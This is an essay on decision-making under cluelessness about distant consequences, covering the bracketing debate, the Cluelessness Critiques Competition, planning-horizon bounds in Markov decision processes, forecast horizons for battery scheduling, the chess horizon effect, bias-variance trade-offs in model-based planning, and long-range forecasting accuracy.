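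Dividing lives into moments raises further problems. Suppose someone can enjoy a snack only by leaving broken glass in the ground, where it will probably cut somebody badly in a hundred years. The act also has large effects on the distant future, and nobody can tell whether they are good or bad. If these effects could make the injured person's life as a whole better or worse, the comparison for her is indeterminate. Both rules then leave her out, so they favor leaving the glass for the sake of the snack. Treating the moment of injury as a separate beneficiary makes the cut count again, which seems an improvement. But many future moments, like many future people, will exist only if the chooser picks a particular option, so the difficulty with Ana and Ben returns.

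### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Kollin and colleagues think that bracketing usually favours projects with near-term benefits, because people are generally more clueless about the far future. Those who focus on the far future can reply that some events, such as human extinction, would determine so much of it that their value is clear. Kollin and colleagues answer that people can know extinction would be bad without knowing how to prevent it. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and research on new pathogens might help somebody build a weapon.

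Greaves and William MacAskill doubt that any reasonable set of probability functions would include one on which spending $100 to reduce the risk from artificial intelligence saves only 0.001 lives in expectation. Kollin and colleagues consider this overconfident, partly because of unawareness, the failure to think of possibilities that matter. A person can add a catch-all possibility for everything she hasn't thought of, but there is no principled way to decide how probable it is. They conclude that her set of functions should be very wide.

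DiGiovanni has developed this argument in a series of essays. Tremlett and Aldred (2026) summarise his claim in *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* as being that evidence about the future is so poor that both calculated expected values and informal best guesses should be severely indeterminate. Arepo objected in a comment on the announcement that people can treat unknown effects as having zero expected value until they learn more. DiGiovanni's answer is that not knowing whether the effects are good or bad on balance is no reason to think that the good and the bad are exactly equal. Whenever somebody thinks of a new consequence, their view of the remaining ones should change, which would upset an exact balance.

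He also thinks unawareness can affect near-term comparisons. If a project works through unfamiliar or complicated mechanisms, people may be unable to tell whether it is good even for those it is meant to help next year. Bracketing may therefore set aside some near-term effects and keep some later ones, which makes it different from counting only immediate effects.

For the children who sleep under malaria nets, the benefit probably outweighs any unforeseen side effects. By GiveWell's figures, a net lowers a young child's risk of dying by about a third of a percentage point a year. To cancel that benefit, the unforeseen side effects of a $1 million donation would have to raise her risk by the same amount, which is hard to believe. The comparison is much less secure for everyone now alive, taken together. With about eight billion people alive, a rise of one in 20 million in the risk of a disaster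 that kills everyone would cause 400 deaths in expectation, more than the roughly 364 that the nets prevent. A project that tries to change national politics within five years lacks comparable trial evidence, and whether its benefits outweigh its side effects may be indeterminate even for the people it is meant to help.

Tremlett and Aldred invited people to dispute DiGiovanni's premises or inference, or to suggest what an altruist should do if he is right. They offered up to $50,000 for a decisive objection or a new solution as promising as bracketing. According to the results of the Cluelessness Critiques Competition, 76 people or teams' essays came in, but the judges didn't award that prize and said their minds had "not been significantly changed". Two of the three judges, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, co-wrote the bracketing paper, and the third was Mogensen, so their verdict is only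 weak evidence that the argument is sound.

Some readers wondered whether an essay could win by arguing that people should give up impartial altruism. One judge was open to that but thought any plausible moral view implies that, other things being equal, saving two drowning children is better than saving one. Defenders of such a view would still have to explain how to compare those consequences without becoming clueless again.

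## How far ahead a planner must look

Bracketing is meant for people who can't tell which option the omitted effects favour. People who write programs to run batteries, steer robots or play chess often have an easier problem, because they have a model of what each action leads to. They stop looking ahead mainly to save time or because their forecasts go no further, and they can sometimes use the model to prove that the part of the future they ignore could not change the decision.

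The usual model is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for taking each action in each state, and the probabilities of the possible next states. For a company that fishes a lake, the state might be the number of fish, the action the size of this year's catch, and the reward this year's profit. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the company doesn't need to know how the fish population reached its present size.

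A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its value. The aim is to choose actions that maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards. Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025), in *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*, use a definition that covers both tasks with a fixed number of steps and tasks that never end.

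If a task never ends, a planner can look H steps ahead, find the best plan for those steps, carry out only the first action, and then plan again from the new state. Engineers call this a rolling or receding horizon.

### The most a horizon can leave out

Suppose every reward is between 0 and some maximum, Rmax. The rewards after the first H steps are then worth at most

γ^H × Rmax + γ^(H+1) × Rmax + … = γ^H × Rmax / (1 − γ)

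With γ = 0.99 and Rmax = 1, the whole future is worth at most 100. A planner that looks 100 steps ahead can miss up to 36.6 of this, and it must look 459 steps ahead to guarantee that it misses less than 1. With γ = 0.9, the whole future is worth at most 10, and 22 steps are enough.

Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, call 1/(1 − γ) the planning horizon, which is 100 steps when γ is 0.99. More than a third of the possible value comes after those 100 steps, though the name could suggest that little of importance does.

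If one first action leads every other by at least γ^H × Rmax / (1 − γ) over the first H steps, later rewards can't put another action ahead of it. This test is very demanding. In the 100-step example, the counted rewards can total at most 63.4, and the leading action would need to be ahead by more than half of that.

### The gap between later values

The demanding test allows for the possibility that one action leads to the maximum reward forever and another to no reward forever. The planner can often rule this out. Each state the process could be in after H steps has a value, which is what it is worth from then on if the planner acts as well as possible. In what follows, "best" is the highest of these values and "worst" is the lowest.

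If the planner starts with action A, its total is at least A's best H-step score plus γ^H × worst. If it starts with B, the total is at most B's best H-step score plus γ^H × best. A is therefore the right first action whenever

A's lead over H steps ≥ γ^H × (best − worst)

Suppose γ is 0.99 and every state the process could reach after 100 steps is worth between 90 and 92. A planner that looks 100 steps ahead leaves out about 33 units of value under either action, but a lead of 0.73 is enough to make its choice safe, because the omitted values can differ by no more than that after discounting. Saying that the omitted consequences are "about the same" can therefore mean precisely that the difference between them, discounted to the present, is no larger than the lead on the counted consequences.

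The condition guarantees only the first action in a plan. A fishing company that plans five years ahead will plan to catch every fish in the fifth year, because fish left in the lake after that add nothing to its score. This does no harm if the company makes a new plan every year and the condition holds each time, because it never carries out the fifth year of any plan.

A gap is small when the process soon forgets where it started. Suppose that every year there is a 10% chance of a flood that restocks the lake, and that the number of fish afterwards does not depend on how many there were before. Until the first flood, a full lake can earn at most 1 a year more than an empty one, and after it they do equally well. If β is the yearly chance of a flood, the gap between the best and worst states is at most

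Rmax / (1 − γ(1 − β))

which is 9.2 in this case, compared with 100 for a lake that never floods. The flood also weakens the link between this year's catch and later years. This year's catch can affect the years after year H only if no flood has come by then, so the lead the company needs falls to (γ(1 − β))^H times the gap. To be sure that a lead of 1 is enough, it has to look 20 years ahead instead of 459. Even with no discounting at all, 22 years would do. Tarsney's nullifying events, such as the coup that overturns a constitution, work in the same way.

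Roger, Qian and colleagues (2026) give the general condition in *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning*. At least a share β of the probability for the next state must follow one common distribution, whatever the present state and action. When this holds, each further step of planning multiplies the gap by at most 1 − β, even without a discount factor. In some processes, the outcomes from different starting points begin to overlap only after several steps, and how quickly this happens can depend on how the planner behaves.

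Irreversible actions keep the gap in later rewards wide. If no flood ever restocks the lake, catching the last fish reduces every later reward to zero, while a healthy stock might be worth as much as 100. A company that can't rule out such a mistake, and knows nothing else about the lake, must again look 459 years ahead.

A planner can also afford a shorter horizon if its actions barely influence the next state. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, study planners that have an accurate model but look less far ahead than the problem requires. One of their bounds, which Lefebvre and Durand restate, covers a planner that uses a discount factor g when the right one is a higher number γ:

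loss ≤ d × κ × (γ − g) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − d)))

Here κ is the difference in value, to the planner, between the best and worst states, and d is the largest share of the next state's probability that a change of action can shift. If d is 0, the planner can safely consider only immediate rewards. This applies to a website that recommends films if today's recommendation doesn't affect how people respond to tomorrow's.

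The bound falls slowly at first as d shrinks. With γ = 0.99, g = 0.9 and κ = 2, the loss can be as large as 18 if actions completely determine the next state. If actions can shift only 1% of the probability, the loss can still be as large as 9, because the planner has that small influence at every step. The bound drops to 1.6 when actions can shift only 0.1%.

### A loss with no limit

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) describes a small decision process in which planning with a short horizon can cause an arbitrarily large loss. For example, suppose the planner chooses at each of ten steps between a greedy action with a reward of 1 and a patient action with no reward. After the tenth step, it receives a penalty of M if it chose the greedy action even once.

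A planner that looks ten steps ahead sees ten rewards of 1 but not the later penalty M, so it chooses the greedy option. Its true total is 10 − M, while the patient option would have earned 0. If M is 1,000, the planner ends up with −990, and the loss grows without limit as M increases. The discounted bound doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when the size of each reward is limited.

Replanning at every step doesn't help either. The penalty comes within the planner's horizon at the second step, but by then the planner has already been greedy once and cannot avoid it, so it may as well collect the remaining rewards. In terms of the earlier condition, the gap between the best and worst states after ten steps is M. Starting greedily earns only 1 more over those steps, because a planner that is patient at the first step can still collect 9 from the other nine.

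Nidadala and Guthi are mainly interested in programs that learn from recordings of past behaviour, cut into short clips. In another of their examples, the first choice determines the final reward, but every clip begins after the choice and ends before the reward. Good and bad choices then produce identical clips, so a program trained only on the clips can't learn which choice was better, however many clips there are.

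### Forecast horizons

The gap condition can be hard to use, since finding the best and worst later values may mean solving the problem the planner was trying to avoid. Operations researchers take a more direct approach and look for a forecast horizon, a period long enough that if the planner knows what happens within it, nothing later could change its first decision.

*Solution and Forecast Horizons for Infinite Horizon Nonhomogeneous Markov Decision Processes* (Cheevaprawatdomrong, Schochetman and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes a solution horizon from a forecast horizon. A solution horizon is long enough to give the right first decision for the future that actually comes. A planner might have a solution horizon of ten periods and be unable to tell, because confirming it could require all the later data. A forecast horizon is long enough that the data up to that point prove the decision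 is right.

A battery owner, for example, buys power when it is cheap and sells when it is expensive, and must commit to a schedule for the next 24 hours using a price forecast that extends further. *How long is long enough?* (Prat, Lusby and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple check of whether the forecast is long enough. The owner computes the best schedule twice, once assuming the battery must be as empty as possible at the end of the forecast, and once assuming it must be as full as possible. If both schedules leave the same amount of energy in the battery after the first 24 hours, the forecast is long enough, because any other final charge level would lead to a schedule between the two. If no pair of best schedules agrees on that amount, the forecast is too short.

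Prat and colleagues applied this test to four storage systems over three months, using Danish prices from late 2024. Two of the systems took 9 to 12 hours to fill or empty, and two took 45 to 56 hours. Operators commonly plan 48 hours ahead, but the fast systems often needed more than that, and the slow ones always did. The longest forecast horizon was 410 hours, or about 17 days. The necessary horizon also depended on the order of prices. When the researchers rearranged one set of later prices, it ranged from 36 to 91 hours.

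A horizon that fails the test can still cost the owner very little. The table shows how much profit each system lost compared with using a full forecast horizon. In the first column, the owner planned one day at a time and had to end each day with as much energy as at the start.

| System | One day, fixed ending | Two days | Five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Fast, inefficient | 41% | 6% | 0.1% |
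| Slow | 36% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Slow, leaking energy | 127% | 49% | 0.2% |

Looking five days ahead was often not enough to prove that a decision was right, but it reduced profit by at most 0.2%. Guaranteed limits on the loss can be just as pessimistic. For one day's schedule, planned with a 90-hour forecast, the researchers' formula put the limit at €64.74, but the actual loss was zero. The limit was higher because the formula has to allow for extreme prices arriving at the worst possible moment.

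Some problems have no forecast horizon. One example is a half-full battery that returns 81% of the energy put into it and can fill or empty in an hour. Power costs 100 now, and every later price is forecast to be between 81 and 100. The owner should sell everything now, at the highest price, if the battery must end up empty, but nothing if it must end up full, because replacing the energy would cost more than the sale brought in. As long as prices stay within this range, the right decision in the first hour depends on the required final charge, however far the forecast extends. Discounting would probably help, as Prat and colleagues point out, because it reduces the influence of distant prices.

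Ties between policies cause trouble even with discounting. In an example from Cheevaprawatdomrong and colleagues, a seller is offered either 1 or 2 for an asset in each period and pays a holding cost whenever she refuses. Suppose the two offers are equally likely, the discount factor is 0.9 and the holding cost is 0.35. Refusing an offer of 1 is then worth −0.35 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1, so accepting any offer and holding out for 2 are equally good policies. A tiny change in the holding cost at any date, however distant, makes one policy better than the other.

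She can avoid this problem by refusing the first offer of 1 and accepting a later one just before the cost rises. If refusing committed her to waiting for 2, she couldn't determine from any finite forecast whether to refuse. But the choice would matter very little, since the two policies would be almost equally good.

In *On The Detection of Minimum Forecast Horizon For Real-Time Scheduling*, Ofoe, Wang and Wu (2025) object to the test with two endings because a battery may have several equally good schedules. Two of them can differ after the first day even though another pair would match. The version of the test described above already allows for this, since it requires only one matching pair. Ofoe and colleagues instead computed the best schedule for 91 days of Danish prices and looked for the shortest horizon that reproduced every decision in it. A 60-hour horizon was enough, while a four-hour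 horizon lost more than 40% of the profit. When they made the battery more efficient and removed its leakage, no horizon up to 88 hours reproduced every decision.

Their own objection applies more strongly to their method, which compares each decision with a single best schedule and so counts an equally good alternative as a failure. The 60 hours is also closer to a solution horizon than to a forecast horizon, because it worked for the prices that occurred, but an owner could not have known in advance that it would.

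Whether to pay for a longer forecast depends on how much the extra information could be worth. *Rolling Planning Horizons* quantifies this for a standard problem in which a factory decides when and how much to produce. Its bound on the error from planning only to period T equals the value of knowing all the data after T perfectly. If that value is low, T is far enough ahead.

### Putting a value on the last state

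Instead of looking further ahead, a planner can estimate what the state at the horizon is worth and add this estimate, called a terminal value, to the rewards it has counted. For the fishing company, the terminal value would be a price for every fish left in the lake after year five, which would stop the company from planning to catch them all.

A planner that stops at the horizon and leaves out the terminal value ranks plans as if every final state were equally good, because adding the same constant to every plan's value doesn't change their order. For example, it treats a lake full of fish and an empty one as equally good final states.

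*Planning with a Receding Horizon for Manipulation in Clutter* (2018), on robots that move objects around in crowded spaces, describes how the horizon determines how much a planner relies on its estimate of the value of what comes later. With an infinite horizon, the planner never uses the estimate. With a horizon of zero, its behaviour depends entirely on the estimate, and if the estimate gives the true value of every action, the planner needs no lookahead. With a short horizon, the planner uses both lookahead and the estimate.

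Suppose the estimate is wrong by at most ε in any state. Each action's estimated total is then wrong by at most γ^H × ε, so the action that looks best can be worse than the truly best one by at most

2 × γ^H × ε

A planner that makes an error this large at every step loses at most 2γ^H ε/(1 − γ) in total. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, looking 100 steps ahead limits the loss from one decision to 0.73. The limit for the whole run is 73, which is a weak guarantee because the whole future is worth at most 100. Looking 459 steps ahead lowers the limit for the whole run to about 2. These limits assume that the errors always favour the wrong action. An estimate that is too high by the same amount in every state does no harm, even if that amount is 50.

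The planner can improve its estimates as it goes. In *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019), the planner adds the rewards over the next h steps to the stored value of the state it expects to reach, and stores the result as the starting state's new value. Later rounds can then use the new value.

In an experiment in *Model-based Lookahead Reinforcement Learning* (2019), planners with a learned terminal value did better than planners without one at horizons of 2, 5 and 20 steps. With a terminal value, looking 5 steps ahead worked about as well as looking 20 steps ahead, possibly because errors in the planner's model build up over a longer horizon.

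A bad rule for the end of the planning period can be costly. The battery owners who had to end each day with the same charge they started with lost between 16% and 127% of their profit. A better rule is to give the energy left in the battery a reasonable price as its terminal value, which owners can estimate from past electricity prices. A donor choosing between nets and cash has no similar data on what a somewhat larger population will be worth in fifty years. She can still choose a terminal value for it, but the reasons on both sides that made her clueless about later effects make her equally clueless about that value.

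### Losses pushed past the horizon

Chess programs have always relied on terminal values. A typical early program examined every sequence of moves to a fixed depth and scored the final positions, largely by counting the pieces left on each side. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Hans Berliner (1973) described what he called the horizon effect, an error that comes from combining such a score with a rule for when to stop searching.

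ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* illustrates the horizon effect with a position from Berliner's doctoral thesis in which Black's pawns are about to trap and capture a white bishop. Any human player can see this, but the program searches only about three half-moves (single moves by one player) ahead.

Suppose a chess program playing White searches three half-moves ahead, and its bishop is trapped. If it makes a quiet move, Black captures the bishop on the second half-move, and the program calculates a loss worth about three pawns. If it instead pushes a pawn to attack a black knight, Black takes the pawn, White makes another move, and the search ends before Black can capture the bishop. The program calculates a loss of only one pawn, so it gives up the pawn. On its next turn the bishop is still trapped, and the program may sacrifice another pawn to delay the capture again. It eventually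 loses the bishop as well as the pawns.

A passage by Tony Marsland on the Chessprogramming wiki describes the same pattern, in which delaying moves hide an inevitable loss while weakening the position or giving up more material. A deeper search helps only if White runs out of delaying moves before the search reaches its new limit.

The horizon effect is worse than an occasional bad estimate because the program compares thousands of sequences and picks the one with the best score. If any sequence delays the loss until just after the last move the program examines, the program will probably choose it. Similarly, a manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit might pay to postpone a loss until January.

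### A horizon that keeps moving

A planner that always looks the same number of steps ahead can also keep changing its plan. Suppose a bond is worth 100 today and gains 1 each day until its owner cashes it in. An owner who cares only about today and tomorrow plans to cash it in tomorrow, for 101. When tomorrow comes, she can get 102 by waiting one more day, so she waits again. Every plan she makes includes a payment, but she keeps postponing it and never receives anything.

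*Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) describes an agent with a two-step horizon that behaves as badly as possible for a similar reason. An owner with a fixed end date doesn't have this problem. If she cares only about the first 30 days, she plans to cash in the bond on day 30 and has no reason to change that plan. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) also note that a sliding horizon of fixed length is inconsistent over time, while a fixed lifetime is not. Ordinary discounting is also consistent. With a discount factor of 0.98 a day, tomorrow's 101 is worth about 99 today, so the owner takes the 100 at once.

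However, someone has to choose the end date of a fixed lifetime. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out that how long people let a system run often depends on how well it performs, and that for every horizon, some task needs a longer one. As the end date approaches, the owner also starts to ignore consequences that are only days away because they fall after it, which makes little sense if what she manages will outlast her plan.

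A sliding horizon may rarely do this much damage in practice. *Time Consistent Discounting* suggests that game-playing programs seldom have serious trouble with it, presumably because few strategic games keep offering a slightly better reward for waiting.

### Cutting unlikely branches

A planner can leave out unlikely outcomes instead of those beyond a horizon. Gabaix and Laibson (2000) asked people to choose between options in decision trees, which are diagrams of payoffs and the possible routes from one to the next. They proposed that people follow each branch until the chance of getting that far falls below a cutoff, and ignore the rest. The cutoff probability is the only setting in this rule, which they called "follow the leaders".

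Limiting how many steps ahead a planner looks and dropping improbable branches can miss different losses. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0, and each of two projects pays 5 immediately. The first is certain to lose 20 at step twelve, so without discounting it is worth −15. A planner that looks ten steps ahead misses this loss, but one that has no step limit and drops branches with a probability below 1% counts it. The second project has a 1-in-200 chance of losing 2,000 at the next step, so it is worth −5. The ten-step planner counts this loss, but the planner with the probability cutoff ignores it.

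The gap condition works both for dropping branches and for stopping at a horizon. Each dropped branch gets the same default value, somewhere between the worst and the best it could be worth. If the dropped branches have a total probability of at most p under either option, the ranking is safe when the lead is at least p times the gap between best and worst. For a horizon, γ^H replaces p. The conditions match because a discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect on expected value as a 1% chance at each step that everything ends, and γ^H is then the chance of getting past step H.

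This guarantee depends on the total probability of the dropped branches, which a cutoff for each branch does not limit. If an option has 1,000 equally likely outcomes, each has a probability of 0.1%, so a 1% cutoff drops all of them.

People seem to simplify selectively. In *Bounded Rationality and Directed Cognition*, Gabaix and Laibson (2005) tested a related model, in which people use partly short-sighted calculations to decide what to think about next. The model explained choices in complicated one-person games better than one in which people choose perfectly and thinking takes no effort. This is evidence about how people save effort, but it doesn't show how much they lose by doing so.

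Chess programmers tried a third kind of cut, dropping moves that looked bad. According to Marsland's *Computer Chess and Search*, an early version of the program Blitz used a quick evaluation to discard some moves in every position, but the time saved was often not worth the risk. A move that appears to throw away a queen can be the one that wins the game. The program, by then called Cray Blitz, stopped discarding moves this way when a faster computer became available.

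## When looking less far ahead works better

If a planner has an accurate model of what its actions lead to, looking less far ahead can save computing time but can't improve its decisions. Most planners have to estimate the model from data, and looking less far ahead can then improve their decisions even if computing time is unlimited.

Suppose a fishing company has records of only a few seasons. It fished lightly in two of them, and both times the stock happened to triple. If the company plans 30 years ahead, it may base the whole plan on that coincidence. Planning only one year ahead means ignoring the real benefits of leaving fish in the lake, but the coincidence does less damage.

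Errors also build up along a plan. A model with a 95% chance of predicting each step correctly has a 74% chance of getting six steps in a row right, but only a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right.

Statisticians call this a trade-off between bias, the error that remains after averaging estimates from many datasets, and variance, how much an estimate changes from one dataset to another. Suppose option A leads by 2 on the counted effects and B leads by 1 on the omitted ones, so A is better by 1. A planner who uses an unbiased estimate of the omitted difference with a standard deviation of 10 picks A only 54% of the time, while one who ignores the omitted effects always picks A. But if B's lead on the omitted effects is 3, B is better by 1. Ignoring those effects then always gives the wrong answer, while using the estimate still gives the right one 54% of the time.

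### Fewer policies to choose from

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains how the horizon affects this trade-off. Its planner estimates the transition probabilities from data, treats the estimates as true, and finds the best policy, a rule for what to do in each state. The planner may use a discount factor g lower than the true factor γ, but the policy's actual value is still calculated with γ.

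A planner that compares many policies is more likely to pick one that looks good only because of errors in its model. If every policy is really worth 50 and the planner's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5, the highest estimate will average about 58 among ten policies and about 66 among 1,000.

Jiang and colleagues fix the rewards and count the policies that could be optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities. If g is 0, only immediate rewards matter, so only one policy qualifies unless two actions tie. With A actions and S states, the number rises to at least A^(S−2) as g approaches 1, provided some states have better rewards than others. With two actions and ten states, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

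Raising the discount factor g never removes a policy from the set. To prove this, Jiang and colleagues take a process in which a policy is optimal and slow it down by adding a chance of staying in the same state at each step. With the right chance, a planner with a higher g ranks policies in the slowed process exactly as a planner with a lower g ranks them in the original. For discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, the added chance is 91%. Jiang and colleagues did not establish whether the set grows gradually or suddenly, but *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that it appears to grow gradually.

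They then prove a limit on the planner's loss:

loss ≤ Rmax × (γ − g) / ((1 − γ)(1 − g)) + 2 × Rmax × s / (1 − g)²

s = √(ln(2 × S × A × N / δ) / 2n)

Here N is the number of policies in the set, n is the number of times the planner has observed each action in each state, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. The first term limits the bias from using the wrong discount factor. The second term, which shrinks as n grows, limits the loss from errors in the estimated model.

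With γ = 0.99, g = 0.9 and Rmax = 1, the bias term is 90, while the whole future is worth at most 100. The term is this large because it counts all the weight the planner removes from later rewards as lost value. This is very pessimistic, since the term is still 90 when actions don't affect the next state and the planner loses nothing. Jiang, Singh and Tewari's bound was 18 for the same two discount factors, with states that differed in value by at most 2.

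The trade-off is easier to see in terms of the planning horizon h = 1/(1 − g). With γ = 0.99 and Rmax = 1, the whole limit becomes

100 − h + 2sh²

Each extra step in the horizon reduces the bias term by 1, but the estimation term grows with the square of the horizon. If we ignore the slow effect of N, the limit is lowest at a horizon of h = 1/(4s). Since s is proportional to 1/√n, four times as much data doubles the recommended horizon.

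However, the limit is useless as a guarantee for small datasets. With ten states, two actions, all 1,024 policies in the set, a 5% chance of failure and 20 observations of each action in each state, the limit is about 207 for g = 0.9, more than twice what the whole future could be worth. Using the formula to choose a horizon would give ten steps only with about 11,000 observations of each action in each state, and the limit would still be 95. The limit explains why the best horizon grows with the amount of data, but it is a poor way to choose a horizon.

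### Experiments with estimated models

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 randomly generated processes with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. For each process they created 1,000 datasets of each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 runs of ten random actions each. The smallest datasets averaged 2.5 observations of each action in each state, and the largest averaged 25.

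In a typical process, the loss fell and then rose as g increased. The best g grew with the amount of data in almost every process, but its average stayed between 0.4 and 0.65 in the paper's chart. Those values correspond to planning horizons of about 1.7 to 2.9 steps, while the true horizon was 100 steps.

These processes were well suited to short horizons. Each action could lead to any of five states, chosen at random from the ten, so few mistakes had lasting effects. Looking only two steps ahead would work much worse when managing a lake that never recovers from overfishing.

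No single value of g was best for every amount of data, so Jiang and colleagues tried choosing g by cross-validation. They estimated the model from part of the data and tested the resulting policy on a model built from the rest. This gave losses close to those of the best fixed value at each dataset size. They warn that the test can favour short-sighted policies when the held-back data are scarce, because a model built from little data makes the process look less random than it is.

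They also studied a planner that had an accurate model but could simulate only a limited number of possible futures. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations, an intermediate planning depth always did best, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations. A shorter horizon can therefore work better even with an accurate model, when the planner can sample only some of the futures the model allows.

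Later researchers looked for other ways to set the horizon. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Xiao, Wu and colleagues trained a program to estimate how quickly its model's errors would build up around each state, and to look further ahead where the model was more reliable. The program learned more efficiently than the alternatives they tested. In *POMRL* (2022), accurate prior knowledge of the transition probabilities, like more data, reduced the planner's loss and raised the best discount factor.

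More recent rolling-horizon planners learn a model from experience and use it to predict the results of many action sequences. *HaM-World* (2026) describes one such planner, which controls simulated bodies and has a learned terminal value. The researchers trained it with a six-step horizon and then changed only the horizon.

| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best horizon | Return at best horizon | Return at 20 steps |
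|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 58.9 | 12 | 63.6 | 61.7 |
| Running | 184.4 | 14 | 196.2 | 168.1 |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 254.0 | 6 | 254.0 | 36.0 |
| Reaching for a target | 150.6 | 6 | 150.6 | 126.0 |

Planning 20 steps ahead gave lower returns than planning six steps ahead on three of the four tasks, and took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long per decision. The model's predictions were less accurate further ahead, which probably explains part of the decline. But the return fell by only 16% on the reaching task and by 86% on the finger task, even though the error after 20 steps was larger on the reaching task. The planner also considered the same number of action sequences at every horizon, so it searched the longer plans less thoroughly. A planner trained for 20 steps and given more computing time might do best with a longer horizon.

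Prediction errors hurt a planner only if they change which plan looks best. In a test with 64 candidate sequences, *HaM-World*'s planner picked the best one 33% of the time, compared with 15% for an earlier planner with larger errors. But predicting the next step accurately is not enough to plan well. Of the three versions of another learned model compared in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), the one that predicted a single step best was the worst at long-range planning. Three versions are too few to show why, especially since they also differed in how much of the past they used.

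### What the planner cannot observe

More data does less to improve a poor model under partial observability, when the planner can't see everything that affects what happens next. Suppose the fishing company can count its fish but can't tell how old they are. Lakes with the same count may then have very different futures, and a model based on the count alone will predict an average of them. Collecting more years of data will reduce the estimation error, but not the error from leaving out the ages. The best horizon may therefore stay short unless the company can infer the ages from earlier catches.

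In *HaM-World*, hiding a random 30% of the observations at each step reduced the planner's return on the finger task from 254 to 92. Without a memory of earlier observations and actions, the planner scored only 34 on the ordinary version of the task. These tests didn't vary the horizon, so they don't show how far ahead a planner with missing information should look. Intermediate depths did best on the partially observable task where Jiang and colleagues varied the number of imagined runs, but they didn't run a fully observable version for comparison.

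### Rules of thumb for people

People also have to decide with poor models and limited time. In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) defend rules of thumb that simplify or ignore long-run consequences. They start from the view that most options get nearly all of their expected value from effects on the distant future. For example, getting up early might help a philosopher write a book that people still read in two thousand years. If such possibilities dominate the comparison, it is unclear when she should get up, and modelling them all would take far longer than she has to decide.

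Thorstad and Mogensen reject several ways for someone to decide whether to get up early when the long-run effects are uncertain. Gathering more evidence takes even more effort, and its own long-run effects are just as uncertain. If she assigned precise probabilities, her decision might depend on the difference between a 10⁻¹⁶ chance that getting up early prevents a catastrophe and a 10⁻¹⁴ chance that getting up late does, which nobody can detect. Ignoring very small probabilities doesn't help much, because she can't tell which ones fall below the threshold. She also can't assume that the effects cancel out, since she has some reason to think that getting up early will make her more productive.

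Thorstad and Mogensen answer by distinguishing a rational choice from a rational way of choosing. A rule such as getting up at seven on working days can be a sensible way to choose even if it ignores most of what is at stake. They write that such rules often "produce effective decisions without demanding too much of ordinary decision-makers".

The argument about effort seems right for everyday choices. The philosopher can observe how much time she saves, and she has little reason to think she would find a better time to get up by calculating for hours. The argument is less helpful to a foundation spending $100 million, which can easily afford a few months of research. Thorstad and Mogensen accept that large decisions about the long-term future should be difficult.

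Recommending a rule of thumb to the foundation would require showing that it leads to better decisions even when thinking takes no time or effort. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton made this claim about some simple rules in 2009, and its defenders explain it by the trade-off between bias and variance. Collins presents the opposing view in *In contrast to less-is-more claims, ignoring information is rarely, if ever optimal*. If an estimate is noisy but contains some information, it should usually get little weight, and zero weight is an extreme case.

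Suppose again that A leads by 2 on the counted effects, and that true differences in the omitted effects have a standard deviation of 2 around zero. If errors in estimating those differences have a standard deviation of 10, the best weight for an estimate is about 4%. An estimate given so little weight would almost never change the choice, so the planner might as well ignore it.

Now suppose the true differences have a standard deviation of 1,000 and the errors 10,000. The best weight is only 1%, but the weighted estimate is typically about 100 in size, far more than A's lead of 2. Someone who acts on it chooses the better option only about 53% of the time, but has an expected advantage of about 80, compared with 2 for someone who always picks A. Large errors alone are therefore a poor reason to ignore the distant future if the true differences are also large.

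This calculation assumes that the estimates have no systematic error and contain at least a little information. Jiang and colleagues could check such assumptions because they knew the true process, and a company can test its model on held-back data. But a donor has no data from the next thousand years to test her estimates against. If she tests her methods only on outcomes from the next decade, a method that ignores everything later will look better than it should.

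The forum post *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?* makes a similar objection: rules that have worked well on a small scale may not work over the very long run. I think this defeats the statistical argument for using rules of thumb for long-run outcomes. But detailed long-run calculations have no record of success either. When nobody can tell whether the estimates contain any information, the donor faces complex cluelessness again, and she can't use the evidence on bias and variance to determine which method is more accurate.

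### How far ahead can people forecast?

There is some evidence for periods of a few decades. In 1988 and 1997, researchers asked forecasters how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compares the answers with what had happened by 2022, using the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

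Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average error score of 0.034 on the nuclear questions, compared with 0.057 for other forecasters. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and others 0.092, which was not a significant difference. Errors grew with the length of the forecast on both topics, by about 0.002 a year for nuclear weapons and 0.005 a year for borders. At that rate, the score for borders would be about 0.055 at five years and 0.155 at 25 years.

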